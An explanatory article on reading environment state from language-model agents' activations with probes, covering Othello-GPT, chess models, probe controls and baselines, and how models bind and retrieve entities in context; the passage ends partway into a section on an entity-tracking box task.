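# Reading the state of the environment from a language-model agent's activations

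## What does it mean to read an environment's state from an agent's activations?

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes an action as text, the program carries it out in some environment (a file system, a web browser, a text adventure), and the result comes back to the model as more text. The environment changes as the agent works, so the agent needs up-to-date information about its state, such as which files it has already edited or which door it left open. Some of this information is in the text the model receives. Some may also be in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while processing the text. Researchers look for it there with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a chosen fact about the environment from the activations.

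The method became known through work on board games. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used it to recover the positions of the discs from the activations of a model trained only on lists of Othello moves. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) took on the harder case of agents. It applied probes to models repairing real software over dozens of steps, and predicted better than chance whether the current code passed its tests. What such a result means depends on several distinctions that are easy to miss, and one small example shows most of them.

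### A key in a drawer

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, an engineering post from 2025, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) writes the loop out. At step t the model has a context

c_t = (s, q, r_1, a_1, o_1, …, r_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}),

which holds the system prompt s, the task q, and every earlier thought r, action a and observation o. From this context the model generates a new thought and then an action, the environment returns an observation, and all three join the context for the next step. One complete attempt, from the first prompt until the agent finishes or runs out of steps, is an episode.

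Suppose an agent is working in a simulated house. At step 3 it puts a brass key in a desk drawer and shuts the drawer. It works in the kitchen for the next twenty steps. At step 24 its subgoal is to open a locked chest, for which it needs the key.

The environment state at step 15 includes the key being in the drawer, whether or not the agent can see it. The observation at step 15 is a line or two about the kitchen. The context at step 15 is everything the model has received and written so far, including a sentence from step 3 about the drawer. *State2State* (2026) points out that in many environments the agent never gets the full state, only observations that result from it. Environments also differ in how much hidden state they have. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) contrasts terminals and operating systems, which keep an internal state that each action changes, with web search, where the conversation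 history contains whatever state there is.

The context can lose information about the environment that is still true. When a context window is nearly full, many agent programs summarise it and start a new window from the summary. An Anthropic post calls this compaction and warns that a careless summary may drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. If the summary omits the drawer, the key is still there, but the model no longer receives any text about where it is.

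The context can also go stale. If someone else in the house moves the key at step 12, the sentence from step 3 is still there but is now wrong. A belief state represents this uncertainty formally. *Beyond Memory* (2026) gives it as b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t), the probability that the environment is in state s given the interaction history h_t. If only the agent moves things, the history determines where the key is, but if other people move things too, even an ideal reasoner would grow less sure with every step that the key is still in the drawer. A test of whether an agent loses track of its environment should therefore begin with facts that only the agent can change.

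### Where the fact could sit inside the model

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream.

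Most of what happens in a layer concerns one token at a time. The exception is attention, which Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, describe as the only operation that makes tokens depend on one another. From each token's residual stream the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors (this sort of key has nothing to do with the brass one). To update the current token i, it compares that token's query with the key of each token j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values accordingly:

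a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d_k), output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j,

where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. A final matrix then maps the sum back into the residual stream. The model keeps the keys and values of all past tokens in memory, the KV cache, so that it need not compute them again. They add no information of their own. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that deleting the cache and recomputing it produces identical text.

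At step 24, the words about the drawer can reach the current token through the attention keys and values stored at step 3. The model may have copied the key's location forward, so that the residual stream at step 15 already carries it, or the location may have stayed at the tokens of step 3 until a query at step 24 matched it. A probe at step 15 would succeed in the first case and fail in the second, though the agent might fetch the key equally well in both. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found something close to late retrieval in models that read about objects moving between boxes. The final token's activation represented the contents of the box being asked about, but held no usable map of the others. A probe that fails mid-episode is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

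Copying forward also matters because some systems save memory by discarding the oldest keys and values. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes how information from the discarded tokens may survive in the states of the tokens that remain. An activation could therefore still contain information about the drawer after the system has discarded the tokens that described it.

### What a probe is

Let h be the residual stream after layer l at a chosen token of step t, a vector of d numbers, and let y be the true value of some fact at that step. A linear probe predicts

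p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b),

where W holds one row of d weights for each possible value of y, and b one constant for each. Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct labels, and leaves the language model alone. For the brass key, y might take four values: in the drawer, in the agent's hand, on the table, elsewhere. With d = 2,048, the width of both models that Silva and colleagues studied, the probe has 8,196 adjustable numbers, which is tiny beside the model. A nonlinear probe puts a further step in between. The one that Li and colleagues used has the form softmax(W_1 ReLU(W_2 h)), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and it can pick up combinations of features that no single weighted sum captures. The price is ambiguity. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews evidence that nonlinear probes may score well by memorising surface patterns in their own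 training data.

*Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) uses "probing" differently, to mean an agent using one of its steps to check the environment.

The labels come from outside the model. In a simulated house, the simulator records where the key is. For software, Silva and colleagues saved the program after every edit, ran the tests on each version, and used the result to label every token the model generated until the next edit. To save storage, they recorded activations only at every fifth token.

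How the data is split matters more for agent episodes than for isolated sentences. Steps 14 and 15 of an episode share almost all their text, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe can do well by recognising the episode. Silva and colleagues therefore kept all attempts at a given task on the same side of the split. Filtering also matters. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained their probes only on problems that the model had answered correctly. That is sensible for studying how a computation works, but in a study of failing agents it would remove the runs of interest.

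Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, misleads when one answer dominates. If the key is in the drawer at 900 of 1,000 test steps, a probe that always answers "drawer" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each class, so with two classes that constant answer gets 50%. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and the constant answer gets 0.5. On one of the two benchmarks of Silva and colleagues, more than 92% of the labels for whether the program parses were positive, so a constant "yes" would have been more than 92% accurate, while the AUROC of the trained probes stayed below 0.60. AUROC can also mislead when the probe predicts failure. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show that a predictor's AUROC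 can be high across tasks and at chance between runs of the same task.

### In the context, decodable, used

People tend to confuse three claims about the key: that its location is in the context, that a probe can decode the location from an activation, and that the model uses the location when it chooses an action. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

In a deterministic model, the complete input fixes the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) concludes that a probe can show how the model has represented and organised the information in its input, but not that the model has information absent from that input. A good enough reader of the transcript could also work out where the key is. The interesting result is that a simple weighted sum of the activations at step 15 can recover the location, and more accurately than cruder cues would allow. A probe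 therefore has to beat the accuracy that those cues alone would give.

A model can get a fact wrong even when the fact is in its context and decodable from its activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that set one variable to "apple" and, after some filler, another to "banana". After more filler, the prompts ended with a question about the first variable. On trials with 256 tokens of filler where Qwen2.5-3B named the wrong candidate, a linear probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got 0 of 400 trials right, but it got 399 right when the experimenters restated the correct value every 128 tokens near the question.

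When a probe reads the correct state from an agent's activations but the agent acts wrongly, the information may still have reached the model's output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal odds, let the last activation equal Z, and let the model's scores for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and Z − 2, respectively. The score for answer 1 is then −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. A probe of the activation is right on every error, but Z can also be recovered exactly from the scores. The information reached the output, and the model erred because it ranked the answers badly. Similarly, a probe that finds the drawer while the agent walks to the wrong room shows that a correct record and a wrong action can coexist, but not what caused the error.

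To find out whether the model uses a fact, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation and checking whether the behaviour changes. Liang and Pan did this with a small transformer that they had trained to do chained arithmetic across six internal "thought" positions. A probe could decode an intermediate result at all six. They then took pairs of problems that differed in that result and copied activations from one into the other. Doing this at the first position changed the model's answer to that of the other problem in 80.1% of cases. At the fifth position it did so in only 0.5%, even though the probe could still decode the result there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split among the features that a probe relies on. Altering some of them changed only the probe's prediction, while altering others also changed the model's behaviour.

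### The hypothesis, and why it matters

One hypothesis about why agents fail is that the environment's state becomes less decodable from their activations during an episode, and that this decline predicts whether they abandon a subgoal. In the example, the key never moves, so the probability that a probe gives to "drawer" would stay level from step 4 to step 23 if the state remained equally decodable. Under the hypothesis, that probability falls, and among repeated attempts at the same task, it falls furthest in those where the agent later leaves the chest unopened.

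The decline could be real but harmless if the model retrieves the location from the tokens of step 3 as soon as the chest comes up. A low reading could also identify the failing runs even if readings didn't decline on average.

An agent abandons an intermediate goal when it stops pursuing it while the goal is unfinished, still needed and still reachable. The definition is strict because agents also stop doing things for good reasons. An agent that opens every cupboard in the house at step 24 has lost track of where the key is, but it hasn't abandoned the goal of finding it. The closest evidence so far concerns beliefs that an agent writes down, which are easier to check than activations. In Song and Cai's spatial environments, the accuracy of those beliefs fell below a threshold an average of 2.42 steps before the agent's actions broke down. The median gap was zero, so much of the average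 comes from a minority of episodes in which the beliefs failed long before the actions did.

An agent that has lost track of the environment's state can produce the same transcript as one that has lost track of its goal. Suppose the agent tries the chest, finds it locked, and goes to tidy the kitchen. It may have no usable record of the key, or it may no longer be trying to open the chest. Coding agents do something comparable. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite a summary of 11,583 attempts to repair software. In 27% of the failed attempts, the agent opened a file that needed changing but never edited it. The two researchers note that nothing yet connects these omissions to the errors they study with probes.

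Lost state and lost goals need different repairs. For lost state, one can restate the fact near the point of use, have the agent check the drawer, or keep notes outside the context. For a lost goal, one has to restore the goal, for instance with a to-do list that the agent rereads. Telling an agent where the key is does little good if it is no longer trying to open the chest. It is also unsafe to apply every repair all the time, since each check uses up a step. When Song and Cai removed the agent's own uncertainty from the rule that decides what to check, its beliefs became more accurate (49% correct at the end, up from 43%), but it finished the task less often (8.2% of the time, down from 20.5%).

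## How was board state decoded from game-playing models, and which checks make a probe believable?

Board games avoid most of the difficulties of studying the brass key. The rules determine the state exactly, a short program can label every square after every move, and experimenters can predict how a successful edit to the model's activations should change its behaviour. Researchers have used board games both to show that probing works and to find out how it misleads. The most studied case is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves.

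### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. Discs never leave the board, but they can change colour many times, so working out who owns a square from a record of the moves requires tracking the captures.

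Li and colleagues wrote each game as a string of tokens, with one token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. They trained a transformer with eight layers and a 512-number residual stream to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. The training data did not include the rules, the state of the board or whose turn it was. The model's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. Memorising games cannot explain this improvement. Black has four possible opening moves, and when the team removed from the training data every game that began with one of them, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

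They then trained a separate probe for every square at every layer to classify the square as empty, black or white. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4% on the trained network and 26.7% on a network with random weights, so training the network had barely made the board easier to decode linearly. Probes with one hidden layer did far better on the trained network, with a lowest error rate of 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the random one. The team concluded that the model represented the board in an inherently nonlinear form.

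In reviewing the experiment, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the further possibility that the probe, not the model, computed the board. The activations contain information about the moves, and a flexible enough probe could in principle work out the captures from it. The same kind of probe failed on the random network, which is some evidence against this. But a trained network might only pass the moves along in a form that is easier to decode than a random network's.

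Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence. An Othello game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If black opens at C5, capturing D5, white can legally reply at C4, C6 or E6. Suppose an experimenter then alters the model's activations until the probe classifies D5 as white again. On that altered board, C6 is illegal, and B5, D3 and F5 have become legal. The model cannot have met this position in training, because black's opening move must capture a disc. If its predictions nevertheless switch to the new set of legal moves, they must depend on whatever the experimenter altered.

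Li and colleagues ran this test on 2,000 positions. In each they chose one square and a new state for it, giving an edited board B′, and adjusted the activation x of the last token by gradient descent,

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probe's output, L its error measured against the edited board, and α the step size. They then let the model compute its next layer, made the edit again, and carried on to the last layer. The repetition matters. In an example they illustrate, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and the change held only after further edits. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) offers an explanation: several layers help to build the board and several make use of it, so one layer may be enough for reading the state but not for controlling it.

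The team scored each edit by taking the model's N most likely moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counting the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. On 1,000 boards that legal play could reach, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without an edit to 0.12 with one. On 1,000 unreachable boards, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the conclusion about nonlinearity by changing only the labels for the same trained network. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe's best accuracy rose from 75.0% with black and white labels to 99.6% with the new ones.

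The short game shows why. After black's C5, let white reply at E6, which captures E5. The occupied squares then have these labels:

| Square | After C5 (white to move) | After E6 (black to move) |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| D4 | black, yours | black, mine |
| D5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |
| E5 | black, yours | white, yours |
| E6 | empty | white, yours |

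D4 keeps its colour over these two moves, but its relative label flips because the turn has passed. E5 changes colour and keeps its relative label. Suppose the activation holds a number m for D4 that is +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and a number p that is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. D4 is black exactly when mp = +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, s = wm + vp + b, which must be positive in the two black cases and negative in the two white ones. The black cases give w + v + b and −w − v + b, and the white cases give w − v + b and −w + v + b. Each pair adds up to 2b, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative, and no choice of weights works.

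The worry that the nonlinear probe did the model's computation was partly right. The probe's hidden layer converted ownership into colour, which is an easy step because colour is the product of ownership and whose turn it is, but the model had already computed the captures.

"Mine" and "yours" are also the natural terms for the task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) points out that the network predicts moves for black and white in turn, and that a move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves. Probes on the paper's own Othello models showed almost the same gap in accuracy, about 76% for black and white labels against 99.5% for "mine" and "yours".

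Labelling squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with one addition at each layer, x′ = x + αd, where d is the probe's direction for one of these labels on the chosen square. Flipping a disc left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 with no edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

They describe the earlier choice of labels as "projecting our preconceptions". This risk is greater with agents, because nobody knows in advance which terms the model uses to represent its environment. A probe for "the key is in the desk drawer" might fail on a model whose activations instead distinguish objects within reach from objects in other rooms. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher picked the wrong variable.

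### Chess, and games that people played

Random games make unusually clean training data. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 110,000 championship games, and it proposed illegal moves 5.17% of the time. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, notes that linear probes and edits worked badly on that model and suspects that it was trained on too few games. Karvonen trained two chess models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, written as raw characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

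A chess square can be in 13 states: empty, or holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen trained one set of linear probes on positions where white was to move and another on positions where black was, so neither set had to account for whose turn it was. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Probes on untrained networks reached about 75%, presumably because so many squares are empty or still hold their starting piece.

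Karvonen deleted the piece that the model was about to move from the model's internal board by subtracting the piece's probe direction from the activations, leaving the written game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, the illegal moves were typically attempts to move the missing piece. The method was imprecise, though. In one illustrated case, deleting a pawn on C2 also blurred the probe's reading of the other pawns. When an edit affects more than its target, a change in behaviour is weaker evidence about the one fact the experimenter meant to alter.

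Probes also recovered an estimate of player skill, which is not part of the board state but is needed to predict human moves. A linear probe on the activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the larger model's win rate against the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began from scrambled positions.

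### Ruling out the probe's own cleverness

All these results rest on comparisons, and each comparison excludes a different mistake.

An untrained network has the same architecture and input as the trained one but has learned nothing, so whatever a probe reads from it comes from the input and the probe's own training. This baseline can vary widely between studies. Li and colleagues got 71 to 73% accuracy from linear probes on a random Othello network, whereas Nanda and colleagues got 34 to 37%, and a trained model looks much better against the lower baseline. A probe that always answers "empty" scores about 46%, so the lower figures probably reflect how the probe was fitted more than what the network contained.

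A shuffled-label control tests whether a probe could score well with no real link between activation and fact. In a game or an episode, shuffling labels across all positions also removes the link between label and position. Othello boards fill up steadily, so a probe that reads only the move number can predict that a square late in the game is probably occupied. That probe would beat the shuffled control and look as if it had read the board. *Refit the Probe* (2026) avoids this by swapping whole label histories between sequences, which keeps the typical label at each position the same. On three synthetic tracking tasks, the control probes stayed at the accuracy that position alone allows (50%, 24% and 18%), while nearly all the real probes came close to 100%.

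*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls on hidden states from successive positions in a model's written reasoning. One gives every state at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. Agent researchers could use the same controls, since the step number of an episode predicts much about which doors are open and which files exist.

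*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the idea of giving a probe a meaningless task. It studied probes that labelled each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The activations do not encode these tags, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

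A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two were nearly equal on parts of speech, but the larger probe could have memorised almost any labelling of the words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on less data and penalising large weights could also raise selectivity, but dropout, the usual remedy at the time, did not reliably do so.

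Even the linear probe memorised a good deal, so linearity alone does not make a probe believable. In a simulated house where keys usually lie in drawers, a linear probe on the token "key" could learn to answer "drawer" without any record of where this particular key went. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task because its best solution is a pure memoriser, which makes the task trivial and quite unlike real language. A probe's ability to memorise random tags may therefore not measure its ability to learn the real rule. In Othello that rule is capturing, so the relevant question is whether a probe could learn captures by itself. A linear probe cannot, because the board is not a linear function of the moves, as Karvonen argues for chess.

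### Decodable and unused

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello models of different depths and could linearly decode the board even from a one-layer model, which made legal moves about 95% of the time. But when they edited the board representation in one-layer models, the predicted moves did not change to match. In the eight-layer model, edits changed the moves as intended in the middle layers but had no effect in the last two. Probes were at or near their most accurate in those last two layers, so choosing the layer with the highest probe score would have meant choosing activations that no longer affected the move.

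Nanda and colleagues also found that the decoded board became less accurate towards the end of the game, and that from about move 30 the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board became fully correct. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every remaining empty square is a legal move, so a simpler rule may sometimes be enough. They could not tell whether the network computed the board less accurately because it didn't need it, or relied on another method because the board was hard to compute. Edits to the board still worked in this phase, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them, so the network was still using the board.

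Li and colleagues grouped squares by how many moves had passed since they last changed. Nonlinear probes of moderate size were most accurate for squares that had held their current state for a while, and less accurate for those that had changed very recently or long ago. The team describes the decline for long-unchanged squares as forgetting. This is an early hint of the fading that the hypothesis about agents depends on, but long-unchanged squares are more common late in the game, when board accuracy drops anyway. Othello-GPT also kept choosing legal moves almost without fail, so the drop in decodability did not mean the model was failing at its task.

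### How much of the board can one guess without captures?

An untrained network is a lenient standard, since it knows nothing about Othello. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, set a more demanding one by asking how much of the board one can predict from simple facts about the moves, without working out any captures. That accuracy is the floor. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows, and in Othello it is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's share of it is

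U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg built up the baseline in steps, starting with a classifier that scored 0.62 from only the move number and the square's position. Adding whether the square was played in the last four moves, by whom, and how far it was from the latest move raised the score to 0.66. Adding who first placed a disc on the square, and how long ago, raised it to 0.80. These last facts give the classifier the board as it would look if no disc had ever changed colour.

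In the two-move game, that board wrongly has a white disc on D5 and a black one on E5, but the other 62 of its 64 squares are right. Mistakes accumulate over whole games, and the floor on occupied squares is only about 0.64.

Garg then trained new probes on the original Othello-GPT, using eight random positions from each of 1,000 games. All positions from the same game went into the same part of the data split.

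| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black/white/empty | nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine/yours/empty | linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe is less accurate than a baseline that uses who placed each disc and ignores every capture. Its 74.5% accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model tracks the board, even though a constant guess scores only 46%. The linear mine/yours probe, by contrast, recovers 92% of what only captures can explain.

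Part of the −0.30 arises because the floor's classifier could combine features nonlinearly and the probe could not. With a linear classifier for both, the floor is 0.762 and the share is −0.07. Garg also gave one linear probe both the simple facts and the activations. Adding the activations changed accuracy by −0.001 for black and white labels and by +0.18 for mine and yours. The conclusion is therefore the same when the comparison uses only linear classifiers.

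The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low, because Garg had only about 4,700 training positions per square. Li and colleagues used far more data and reached 98.3% accuracy. If the same floor applies to their test games, their probe closed about 91% of the gap between that floor and perfect accuracy.

All three rows describe the same network, so the network may contain the information even when a probe trained with particular labels scores below the floor. Garg notes that including a rough rule for guessing captures would raise the floor and lower every share. Researchers therefore have to choose the floor based on the question they are asking, ideally before they see the probe's scores.

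Baselines matter even more for ordinary text. Garg re-examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that only counted words and letter sequences in the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98, and every probe's accuracy fell within the classifier's margin of error. The model may well represent these attributes, but the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that it does. Agent transcripts are more like those conversations than like Othello, because facts about the environment keep appearing in them in plain words. The baseline can also change from one step of an episode to the next, so a change in a probe's raw accuracy over time is hard to interpret without the baseline for each step.

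### How the network computes and stores the board

Nanda and colleagues point out that an eight-layer network cannot replay sixty moves one after another, as a person would, and has to do much of the work in parallel. They traced the simplest part, which is telling empty squares from occupied ones. Attention heads in the first layer pass along which squares have appeared in the move list, and after that step a probe separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. The network also marks which discs the latest move captured. Subtracting the "captured" direction for one such disc cut the errors on the corresponding edited board from 1.686 to 0.486.

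Much of the model's remaining computation looks like a large collection of local rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the true board and the latest move. In layer 5 (counting from 0), trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule checks whether a particular diagonal makes a particular square a legal move. Layers 0 to 4 mostly build up the board state, and layers 5 and 6 turn it into legal moves, which fits Hazineh and colleagues' finding that late edits failed.

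To test the rules, the team switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made a square legal with positions where a different pattern did. Outside the 16 central squares, the square's probability fell to under 1% of its former value in 7.7% of the matching cases and 0.76% of the others. This tenfold difference shows that the rules pick out neurons that do roughly what the trees describe. But in more than 90% of the matching cases, the square kept at least 1% of its former probability, which means that other parts of the network were supporting the prediction. If disabling one mechanism in an agent doesn't change its behaviour, other mechanisms are probably backing it up in the same way.

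On storage, the separate probes for 64 squares leave open whether the network has 192 unrelated directions (three per square) or some common scheme. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to use a common scheme. It learns one vector r_s for each square, one vector f_c for each label, and a linear map that turns the activation h into a matrix B(h). The score for label c on square s is

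r_sᵀ B(h) f_c.

The matrix B represents the binding between squares and labels. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% of the parameters of the ordinary linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method gave only 85%, so the saving comes from the probe's structure and not just from redundancy. The probe was given no information about the board's layout, yet about 60% of the nearest neighbours among its square vectors were neighbours on the board. Swapping one label for another inside B changed the predicted moves as expected, even with several swaps at once.

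Lee and colleagues found that such products give a compact description that fits the network's activations and supports edits, but they do not claim that the network itself computes them. An Othello board has the same 64 squares in every game, so one can train a probe for each, but a coding agent meets new files in every task. A probe that handles "which file" and "what state it is in" separately might carry over to files it was never trained on. Nobody has shown such transfer with this kind of probe in Othello-GPT, where there are no new squares to try.

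### What changes with an agent

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict Othello moves, and every prediction depended on the board, so training directly rewarded keeping track of it. The language models inside agents learned from text of every kind, where keeping a full and current record of an environment is rarely necessary. An agent can often look back at the transcript when a fact comes up, and whether such models keep a running record at all is an open question even for short stories about boxes. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found board layouts in seven language models of different designs, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. But those models had been trained on Othello games for the study, so the result generalises across architectures but is little evidence about agents.

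The moves also determine the Othello board completely, so the maximum possible accuracy is exactly 1 and every probe error comes from the model or the probe. But an agent sees only parts of its environment, and other programs or people may change it unobserved. If a probe is right about a file's state 80% of the time, it may miss the other 20% because the agent's observations didn't contain enough information, and no one can compute the maximum accuracy from the rules as they can for Othello.

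Interventions are also harder to judge in an agent than in a board-game model. After an experimenter flips D5, the rules determine exactly which moves the model should predict, so the experimenter can count its errors. If an experimenter changes an agent's record of the key's location from "drawer" to "table", walking to the table would suggest that the edit worked, but the agent might just as reasonably check the drawer first or read its notes. Judging the edit requires many repeated runs and a comparison with edits of the same size that should make no difference.

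## Does a language model keep a running record of the world, or rebuild it when asked?

When a general language model reads that someone has put a watch into Box 1, it could immediately update an internal record of every box, much as Othello-GPT does with its board. It could also work out what Box 1 contains only if a question about Box 1 comes up. A probe applied before the question should succeed only in the first case. This matters for agents because they spend much of an episode having read facts that they don't need yet.

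### Binding IDs

Both strategies require the model to link each object to the right box. Suppose it reads: "The red box contains the apple. The blue box contains the peach." Knowing which boxes and fruits the text mentions is not enough, because the same words in another order describe the opposite arrangement. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models solve this problem with abstract labels, which they call binding IDs. In the example, the mechanism works like this:

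1. The model gives each pair of box and object its own label, say 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The labels do not depend on which boxes or objects they are.
2. The activations at "red" encode the box and the label 0, and the activations at "apple" encode the fruit and the label 0.
3. The activations at "blue" and "peach" do the same with the label 1.
4. When a question about the blue box arrives, the model retrieves the object that has the same label as the blue box.

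The model appears to add the label as a vector. The activation at object a in pair k is then roughly f(a) + b(k), where f(a) represents the object and b(k) the binding ID. If so, adding b(1) − b(0) at the first object and subtracting it at the second should swap the boxes the model assigns to the two objects.

Feng and Steinhardt ran this test on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, using texts that placed two people in the capitals of two countries. Without edits, the model's accuracy was 99% for the first person and 100% for the second. Swapping the countries' binding IDs lowered it to 0% and 3%, as expected if the answers had been swapped. Swapping the people's IDs as well made the labels match again, and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors had almost no effect.

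A probe can read such links before any question is asked. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, predicted which entity an attribute belonged to from the activation at the attribute's own token, with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.94 on two sets of sentences. But nothing moves in these texts, so the result shows only that models record links as they read.

Later work also suggests that one label per pair is too simple an account. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models combine retrieval by position in the list with retrieval through the queried word and through a pointer directly to the answer word. Tang and colleagues cite its finding that the positional signal is strongest at the beginning and end of the context, which could matter for an agent whose key went into the drawer halfway through a long transcript.

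### The look-back mechanism

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how a model matches a question to an earlier fact. In the two-box example, the model first marks "blue" as the second box. It copies this mark to the token "peach", where it serves as an address. The residual stream at "peach" also holds the payload, the information that the model may need later. When the question mentions the blue box, the model copies the same mark to the last token as a pointer. The attention query formed from the pointer matches the key formed from the address, so attention brings the payload to the last token.

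Llama-3-70B looked back twice when answering questions about short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The first look-back fetched only the position of the right drink, such as "the first drink mentioned", and the second used that position to fetch the word. The analysis covered 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

The evidence comes from copying the last token's activation from one story into another. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 made the model name the drink in the corresponding position of the story it was reading, which was neither its original answer nor the answer to the other story. Copying it after layer 56 made the model name the other story's drink. This suggests that between layers 34 and 52 the model had selected which drink to name but had not yet retrieved the name. A probe at those layers should therefore detect "first drink" well but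 would probably find little trace of "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model stores facts with addresses because it processes text from left to right, before it has seen the question. This would take less work than preparing an answer to every possible question.

### The box task

The arrangement in these stories stays fixed, so a model can look it up. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) tests whether models follow changes, using a task with seven boxes, 100 possible objects and up to 12 operations. Each operation puts an object into a box, removes one, or moves one to another box. The model must then list everything in a given box.

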